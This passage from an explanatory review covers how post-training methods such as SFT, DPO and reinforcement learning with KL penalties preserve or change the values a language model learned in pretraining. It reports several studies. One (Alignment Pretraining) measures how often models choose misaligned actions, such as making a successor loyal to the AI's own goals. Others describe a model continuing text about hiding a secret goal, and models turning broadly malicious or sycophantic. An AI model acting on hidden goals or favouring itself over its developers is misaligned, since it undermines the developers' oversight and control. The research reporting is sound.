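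This matters because ordinary SFT has no such penalty. Suppose SFT raises the share of yes from 30% to 60%. If reinforcement learning then rewards both answers equally, the KL penalty keeps the share at 60%. If yes earns a reward 1 higher and *β* is 1, the share rises to 80%. The base model's 30% affects the result only as far as it survived SFT. Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3 gained more from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT. In that order, a penalty on drift from the start of reinforcement learning would keep the model close to whatever SFT and DPO had produced.

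Some recipes also update the reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the reference can be the current model instead of the SFT model, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a running average that trails behind the model. These choices limit how fast the model drifts more than how far. If a developer trains to completion with a *β* of 1 and a reward advantage of 1, makes the result the new reference, and repeats this twice, the share of yes answers rises from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. The three rounds have the same effect as one round with *β* divided by three.

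The software may not follow the formula exactly either, because it can't add up the divergence over every possible response and has to estimate the total from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that two common estimates are right on average but can still push the model in a biased direction, depending on how programmers build them into training.

### Recipes that drop the penalty

Much of today's reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each against the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed it, arguing that a model learning to work through long mathematical problems has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its version of GRPO scored 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with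 30% for the ordinary version, but the paper attributes the gains to other changes and doesn't test the penalty separately. *UloRL* (2025) soon left the penalty out too.

Public recipes from 2026 vary, and many omit the penalty when a program can check the answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports five training runs on tasks such as software engineering and tool use, none of which used a KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped the penalty because its two processors could not hold both the model and the reference model in memory. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) tested both options, and the average score was 60.2 with the penalty and 61.1 without it. The developers kept the penalty for stability.

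The penalty seems more useful to developers when the reward comes from a model of human preferences. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers set *β* to zero for training on instructions, tool use and long documents, but to 0.03 for training on human preferences, to protect the model's other abilities. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers the previous version, recommends the penalty when preference training collapses early.

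A *β* of 0.03 penalises drift only weakly. A reward advantage of just 0.1 would eventually raise the share of yes answers from 30% to 92%, though this stage lasted only about 30 steps, so the model may have stopped well short of that. GRPO can also magnify small advantages, because the usual version divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. If the responses differ in reward only because some answer yes and others no, a tiny consistent advantage counts as much as a large one. The corpus should have the most influence in near-ties, but this scaling may turn them into clear differences.

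Many recipes also use "clipping", which limits the change in each round of training. *DAPO*'s upper limit removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round. A token that starts at 1% could still reach almost 12% after ten rounds.

Since 2025, developers have also used KL divergence to pull models towards new targets. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate expert models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to minimise its KL divergence from more than ten of them, a method called on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning and this kind of distillation as the standard approach. Distillation can also restore earlier abilities. One of the three teachers for Nemotron-Cascade 2 was its own SFT model, which was still strong at mathematics and was used only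 on mathematical prompts.

None of these projects reports whether the penalty affected a model's opinions. They justify their choices with benchmark scores, stable training or the cost of hardware.

### Staying close without a penalty

Drift can stay limited even without the penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used either SFT or reinforcement learning (GRPO) without a KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated tests, while those trained with SFT lost much more.

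A model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. It explained 71% of the variation among the language models and 96% in a much simpler test with images of handwritten digits. Changes in the networks' internal numbers predicted forgetting much less well in the digit test.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to whose responses the model learns from. In SFT, the model imitates text from elsewhere, which may be very unlike its own. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. They tested this explanation by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers kept it about as close to the starting model as GRPO did. Training on both good and bad examples written elsewhere made it drift about as much as SFT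 did. In the digit test, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so SFT doesn't have to cause more forgetting.

They also proved a version of this result for rewards of 0 or 1. In an idealised setting, training without a penalty ends at the model closest to the starting model in KL divergence among those that always succeed. Suppose half of a model's answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and 30% of the correct ones use American spelling. After ideal training, all of its answers are correct and 30% still use American spelling. The formula with a penalty gives the same result as *β* approaches zero.

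This gives some reason to expect that training on mathematics or code leaves much of what a model learned earlier in place. It is consistent with *DAPO*'s point about long reasoning, because if the starting model almost never succeeds, the closest successful model may still be far from it. But Shenfeld and colleagues started from a Qwen model that had already been through post-training, and they mostly tested knowledge and skills, not values. The proof also doesn't cover graded rewards, such as a reward model's scores. With those, ideal training without a penalty produces only the highest-scoring response, however common the alternatives were in the corpus.

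## How far does post-training change the values a model expresses?

Researchers have compared models before and after post-training to see whether it preserves most of the views a model learned from its corpus or replaces them. They often ask whether post-training "overrides" the corpus, which could mean any of three changes. The model may switch sides, keep its side but stop expressing the minority view, or stop taking sides.

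Suppose a base model answers a question about a policy many times, supporting the policy in 50% of its answers, opposing it in 30% and staying neutral in 20%. The table shows three ways post-training could change these proportions. The average counts support as 1, neutral as 0 and opposition as −1. The stance score ignores neutral answers, as in the comparison of Olmo's training documents.

| Model | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Average | Stance score |
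|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Changed direction | 30% | 20% | 50% | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Narrower spread | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| More neutral | 15% | 76% | 9% | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The more neutral model has the same balance between supporting and opposing answers as before, but judged by its average alone, it looks as if it has moved to the centre. The narrower model's most common answer hasn't changed either, but its average makes it look far more partisan. Studies of post-training measure different columns of this table, which is one reason their results can seem to conflict.

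### Early comparisons with American opinion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The similarity score starts at 1 for a perfect match and falls as more probability has to move, or has to move farther along the scale of options, to turn one set of answers into the other.

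The base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberals, well-educated people and people with high incomes, which roughly fits what OpenAI had reported about InstructGPT's raters. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models.

OpenAI's tuned model text-davinci-003 was less similar to both conservatives and liberals than the base model davinci, so the scores don't show a simple move to the left. Similarity fell from 0.773 to 0.683 for conservatives and from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals. The tuned model's answers were also much less varied. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, whereas people within any group disagree. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%.

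The base models' resemblance to particular groups may also be an illusion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that many tended to pick whichever option was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged the responses over different orders of the options, base models chose each option almost equally often, whatever the question.

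A model that answers at random will still resemble some groups more than others. If one group splits 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 90 to 10, a coin toss scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.60 with the second on Santurkar and colleagues' measure. In the Pew polls, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly split answers within their demographic categories. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when they reordered the options, but that check can't reveal this problem because random answers resemble the same groups in any order.

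### Why incoherent answers look moderate

Political tests have a similar weakness. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 assistants and five base models, ten times each. Most tests placed the assistants left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, where scores run from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social one. The base models scored near the centre, which could suggest that post-training created the lean.

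But the base models' scores were also mostly indistinguishable from random answering. About 42% of their responses were invalid, compared with 11% for the assistants. Even when software could extract an answer from a response, a human reader often interpreted the response differently.

Random answers average out near the centre because left-wing and right-wing choices cancel out. A base model that would score −4 if it always answered coherently will score about −0.8 if it picks at random 80% of the time. A person who holds moderate views on everything could get the same score. Rozado therefore called the result inconclusive, and noted that a lean from the corpus might become visible only once post-training had taught the model to answer questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also warns that a score near the centre of its political test mainly indicates a weak signal.

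Asking for ordinary text avoids some of these problems. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. One analysis counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use unusually often. Others used GPT-4o mini to judge the political leaning of the recommendations and how favorable the comments were. On all three measures, base models leaned left, but less than the assistants did. This fits the finding that Olmo 3's stances kept their direction from stage to stage. It's less clear that post-training strengthened the underlying lean, because incoherent writing would also make a base model's lean look weaker.

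Deliberate post-training can change the political direction of a model's answers. In the 2024 study, Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 6.8 million tokens of text from conservative magazines and authors, along with synthetic right-leaning answers. This moved the model to the right on the tests, with about a millionth as much data as Olmo 3's pretraining used.

Such changes can have side effects. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had models answer World Values Survey questions as people of a given country, sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples, chosen to improve its answers for the five groups it represented worst. The mismatch with real answers fell by 16.8%, but the group Bielik represented worst changed from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

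### Tracking values during training

Most of these studies compare finished models. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, instead trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models repeatedly during training with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

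SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the result depended on the training data. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in less than a tenth of the SFT run. Training the same model on another dataset, Alpaca, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and that of supportive answers by 15.

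These shifts resemble the fine-tuning data. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The topics included both the death penalty and gay rights, so supporting whichever one comes up isn't a consistent political position. Bhatia and colleagues connect this support to a known tendency of synthetic data to be too agreeable.

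Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach values, but earlier assistants generated the responses in both, so SFT passed on habits that OpenAI had trained into those models. WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Alpaca's responses came from text-davinci-003, which gave nearly all its probability to one option in the Pew polls.

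The measured shifts may partly reflect the same problem as in Rozado's tests. GPT-4o had to put every answer into one of three categories, so it may have counted a base model's incoherent answers as neutral. Some of the increase in support after training on Alpaca could then come from the model learning to answer coherently.

### Preference pairs that barely disagree

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model, and it has little further effect once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

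The models' stances mostly stayed close to what they were after SFT. The paper describes the drift as "minimal to no", which is a little strong, since SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points in one case. But most of the changes the paper reports for abortion, immigration and climate change were much smaller.

The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take almost the same stance. They differ mainly in length, tone and style. If two responses both support immigration and raters prefer the clearer one, training on that comparison does little to change the model's position.

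To test this, the researchers built a dataset of clearly opposed responses. They had a Qwen model write one response for a position and one against it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then trained models to prefer either the supportive or the opposing responses. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance gained for the smaller Llama after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic and preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
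|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Death penalty, support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

Preference training can greatly change the values a model expresses when the data favors a particular stance. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) could turn a model that was mostly neutral on abortion into one that expressed firm support or firm opposition.

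The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty, and they found that weakening it allowed larger shifts. This is direct evidence that the penalty can preserve the values a model expresses after SFT. However, their learning rate for DPO was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO, so each DPO update could change the model more. The table doesn't show how the methods would compare at equal rates.

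The models were also small, and each was trained on a single SFT dataset, whereas companies mix many sources and may choose preference data to teach particular values. Still, the paper cites a 2026 report that SFT is also the main source of Gemini's safety properties, so the pattern may extend to larger systems.

### A narrower range of answers

A model can keep the same average opinion and still represent fewer people. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this with 10,000 World Values Survey answers from people in 12 countries. Ziaei gave the model a description of each respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and asked it to predict that person's answer. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

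The study follows Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. WEIRD countries here are Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread, all countries | Spread, WEIRD countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| SFT | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
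| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) halved the spread with almost no gain in accuracy, and later stages did not restore the spread. It fell much more for countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh than for WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model had a spread of 0.71, so the size of the reduction depends on the post-training recipe.

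The base model's predictions varied more than people's answers did, so it reflects human diversity imperfectly. Some of that variation may be noise. The base model also received a plain-text prompt while the other models received a chat prompt, and the test used only six questions.

Good prediction would also produce some narrowing. The models gave one best guess for each person, and best guesses vary less than real answers. A weather forecaster who predicts the likeliest temperature each day will similarly miss most of the extremes. Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses from these descriptions would have about 0.31 of the human spread. But better guesses should also have been right more often, and these were not. Giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time. The overall distribution of predictions also moved further from the real one after SFT.

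One survey question asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o predicted 1 for everyone, as did a Tulu model that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Few people would want an assistant to give 3.44 as its own answer, but these models had been asked to predict other people's answers. Raising the temperature to 1 barely increased the variety of the Tulu model's predictions, so the lack of variety did not come only from always picking the most likely answer.

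A much larger study finds that post-training makes models resemble people less outside questions of value. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. They scored models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families on the probability they gave to each participant's actual response, using the same logarithmic penalty as in pretraining.

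Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the gap has grown in newer Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

A narrower spread can't fully explain this. If post-training only made models more certain of the same favourite responses, those favourites would match people's choices as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that they matched less often. The loss isn't inevitable, since Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from some of these experiments, got better at predicting people's responses in new ones.

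The study provides little direct evidence about values. Many of its tasks are like judging whether "seaplane" is a real word, and the gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks. An assistant that stops making common human errors in logic will predict people less well, but its users will probably prefer it without those errors.

### More neutral answers

Post-training also makes many models less willing to take a side. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models whether they supported or opposed each one. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure". The researchers compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen2.5 14B.

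Neutral answers can make a model seem less consistent than it is. Across five ways of asking for Gemma's view, agreement among its answers fell from 60.8% before tuning to 49.5% after. When the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers, the figures were 67.8% before and 68.2% after. Tuning had hardly changed how often Gemma's answers contradicted each other, but it had made Gemma switch to neutral answers under some wordings and not others.

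The format of the question also affects the values a model expresses. The tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested in 2023 refused only 1–2% of multiple-choice questions, although their developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. Osman and colleagues also asked tuned models to write replies to the posts. Few neutral positions stayed the same across all the ways of asking, and most of the positions that did were for or against. Most models favoured posts by American Democrats over posts by Republicans, so a model that is often neutral can still lean one way when it takes a side.

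*The Neutral Mask* (2026) looked for this change inside a model. It identified five "features", or recurring patterns of internal activity, that responded to political content. All five were sometimes active in the base model, but none was active in the instruction-tuned version on any of 84 prompts. The tuned version used 65% fewer features overall, so the change was not specific to politics. The paper argues that partisan structure survives in the tuned model even though its answers are neutral.

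## What survives from pretraining after post-training?

To measure how much a finished model still depends on its starting point, researchers can take models that differ before post-training, train them all in the same way and check whether they still differ afterwards. Following a single model through post-training shows only how much its answers change.

### Reward models that favour "freedom" or "love"

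Developers use reward models as stand-ins for human raters, but usually build them from language models already pretrained on a corpus. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested whether the starting language model affects the reward model's scores. It compared ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma.

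They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. The reward models scored possible answers from word lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals), with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Another covers communion (relationships with others), with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

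For the positive questions, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based reward models than in the Gemma-based ones, and communion words ranked lower. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models did not generally rank agency words first. Among all the tokens the models share, the ten highest-scoring ones included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma.

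The researchers also tested words for five moral values. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, only the pattern for care clearly reversed. The patterns for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may partly reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

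In an earlier study, the team scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to a few of these questions. One developer had built two reward models with the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

### The same split in the base models

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models themselves. They looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The split appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before post-training.

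They also used the KL formula in reverse. If a reward can turn one model into another, the two models' probabilities reveal what that reward would have to be. For a token with probability *p* in Gemma and *q* in Llama, it depends on ln(*q* ÷ *p*). This ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever output, so the researchers multiplied it by the token's average probability:

score = ½(*p* + *q*) × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

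If Gemma gives a word a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%, the score is 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a million in the other has a much larger ratio but a score of almost zero.

Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. All of these comparisons used a single question.

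### Identical preference data

Christian and colleagues tested whether preference data removes the difference by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference was largest at the start, shrank over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, then levelled off above zero.

Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. More data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built from a third model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and the gap between them and the other two remained even with the most data.

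Another team's reward models still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text, and this may also preserve the model's biases.

The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so some of the initial gap could come from Meta's and Google's post-training. The runs also trained only a small set of added parameters, and training the whole network might close the gap sooner.

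The study compares families of models and does not trace the gap to any group of authors. Llama and Gemma differ in their filters, data mixtures and design as well as in whose text they learned from, so the results can't show that people who value freedom wrote more of Llama's corpus than of Gemma's.

They do show a second way for a corpus to influence an assistant. A KL penalty keeps the assistant close to its reference model, but even without one, the reward can reflect a bias from pretraining. If a developer builds both the assistant and the reward model from the same base model, that bias can enter through both.

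### Honesty and kindness

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similar persistence in assistants. They described situations to a model, such as a friend asking about a cake the speaker would rate one star out of five. The model chose the speaker's reply from eight phrases, including indirect ones such as "not amazing". From these choices, they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

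The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO, for a total of eight runs. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, made both models more informative than HH-RLHF did, which emphasises harmlessness. But Qwen generally remained more informative than Llama, regardless of dataset or method.

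The one exception was the balance that a speaker wants to project, where PPO brought all four of its runs to about the same value while DPO left Qwen and Llama well apart. Their developers had already post-trained both models, so the lasting differences can't be attributed to their corpora alone.

### Adding text about AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the strongest evidence that pretraining text has lasting effects, because it varied the text and kept the post-training the same. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from an ordinary corpus, and another from the same corpus with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had extra synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

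The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written no documents about the situations in the second group of scenarios.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
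|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first group, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra good examples. Without that instruction, adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout.

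Bad examples had a less consistent effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. The paper suggests that more early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, a corpus can push a finished model away from the behaviour it depicts. But when the researchers added bad examples only late in base-model training, post-training did not always remove the resulting increase in misaligned choices.

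Post-training included 150,000 safety examples in SFT, but these mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or seeking power. It therefore did little to counter the documents' effect on the behaviour the test measured. The models were small, the researchers ran each version only once, and they used no reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a small body of text can have lasting effects, but it does not measure the influence of any human authors, because other language models wrote the synthetic documents.

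### Compassion after helpfulness training

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, June 2026) reports a less encouraging result for anyone who wants to instil values before post-training. The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had received extra midtraining on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 coding examples. On 30 English questions about the treatment of animals, the starting model scored 60.2%. The score fell to 35.7% after helpfulness training but did not change significantly after coding training (65.2%).

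The difference also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English. On 84 non-English questions, the helpfulness model scored 22.9% and the coding model 48.6%.

But coding training preserved compassion only with SFT. After reinforcement learning, the helpfulness model scored 15.4% on the full set of questions and the coding model 30.3%, both below the average of about 44% implied by the starting model's results. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the subject of the training data may not explain all of the gap between their scores.

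Helpfulness SFT also lowered scores on a broader English test of moral reasoning, from 58.0% to 46.4%. The model may therefore have become worse at giving careful answers in general, rather than showing less compassion for animals in particular. Seawell and colleagues did not fine-tune an ordinary Llama model in the same way, which would have helped separate these explanations.

### A pull back towards pretraining

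If post-training changes a model only slightly, later training might easily undo the change. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this "elasticity". They treat a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. In their theory, learning from a small new dataset worsens the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the corpus. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

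In one experiment, researchers saved three versions of each model during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Moving a model back toward an earlier version was easier, with lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721).

In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more of the first kind of training deteriorated faster, and the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. But these models also ended with lower scores than models given less of it. If the models were simply returning to the same base model, they should all have ended at about the same level.

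The theory also assumes that a model learns from all the datasets together, so it leaves out the advantage that post-training gets from coming last. Elasticity concerns what happens when someone trains a model further, so it gives no reason to expect an assistant to drift back towards its corpus during ordinary use.

### Is post-training superficial?

In a 2023 paper, Chunting Zhou and colleagues reported turning a base model into a capable assistant, called LIMA, with only 1,000 examples. They argued that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. This idea became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

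Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning, and that "knowledge" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) responded with a more precise version of the hypothesis in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use the pretrained model. The program can include a prompt, training examples or changes to the model, all of which count towards its length. On this definition, post-training is superficial for a task if a short program is enough.

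A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from under 30% to 72.2%. A program the size of an image file raised it to 78.4%, and much larger ones improved it little further. This is good evidence that pretraining had already provided most of what the model needed.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not values. Even if the hypothesis holds for values, a model's original values may not survive post-training. An instruction to oppose every policy the model used to support is very short, so a small amount of post-training could reverse the model's expressed opinions while leaving its knowledge intact, much as one-sided preference pairs did in *Value Drifts*.

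*Represented but misread*, which intervened in models' internal activity at different stages of training, partly supports the hypothesis. Post-training left the representation of the text largely intact, but in some models less of the information was available at the point where the model answers. The hypothesis therefore held for how models represent text, but not for the models as a whole.

Other studies also find that what a model learns in pretraining can survive on average while the details change. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 2 that had and had not trained on certain documents, before and after the same post-training. About 90% of the documents' measurable trace remained, but the documents with the strongest traces before post-training often did not have the strongest traces afterwards (a correlation of 0.32). This study measured memory,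 and values may behave differently.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied models' tendency to defer to a user's opinion. In some models, the ranking of questions by how much deference they produced was stable late in pretraining. Post-training changed that ranking, so the earlier ranking predicted little about the finished model.

### Choosing among characters

According to the persona selection model, post-training selects a character already learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite research that found an internal pattern tracking how assistant-like a model's current character is. The same pattern exists in base models, where it corresponds to helpful, professional people. Other researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o that helped control whether narrow training on bad behaviour made the model broadly malicious. This pattern was also active on quotations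 from morally dubious characters in pretraining text.

Some behaviour is also hard to explain without the corpus. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, using words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very unlikely that anyone rewarded this answer in post-training.

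Some evidence counts against the strictest version, in which post-training only selects. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a request to help poison a city's water. The model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which led to the harmless task, and 1% to "tails". The base model showed no such effect. A preference from post-training had evidently spread beyond the Assistant's text to the model's predictions of the user's text.

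Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities that their base models lacked. Current tools may be better at finding patterns that models reuse from pretraining than at finding new ones, which would make selection look more complete than it is. But Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

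If post-training selects a character from those the model learned in pretraining, it would preserve some of the authors' influence but not the balance of their views. Developers could choose a character that resembles very few authors. But they specify only some of its traits, and the model may infer the rest from people in the corpus who have the specified traits, much as rewarding a model for politeness can also change its opinions.

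### When inheritance should persist

What a model learns from its corpus is most likely to last where post-training teaches nothing that conflicts with it, as with the scenarios about deception and power. It should also last where the conflicting training is weak. The gap between Llama and Gemma was larger after 13,000 comparisons than after 106,000, and preference pairs in which both responses take the same side do little to change a model's stance.

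Values learned in pretraining can also appear to survive because post-training teaches them again, through raters with similar views or through responses from assistants that learned from similar web pages. Comparing one model before and after post-training can't distinguish these relearned values from values that actually survived.

But post-training data can change a value without mentioning it. Training on general helpfulness examples lowered the compassion scores, although the examples were not about animals. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports a similar effect from coding training. The study collected 5,664 one-word answers from a model with extra coding training, using unrelated prompts on which the starting model had been nearly undecided. Training another copy of the starting model on those answers raised its score on a coding test by 5.3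 percentage points more than a matched control, so the coding training had changed the answers systematically. If moral questions behave similarly, unrelated training may most easily change a model's answers to those on which the corpus is almost evenly split.

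## Can corpora be built to represent chosen nations and communities?

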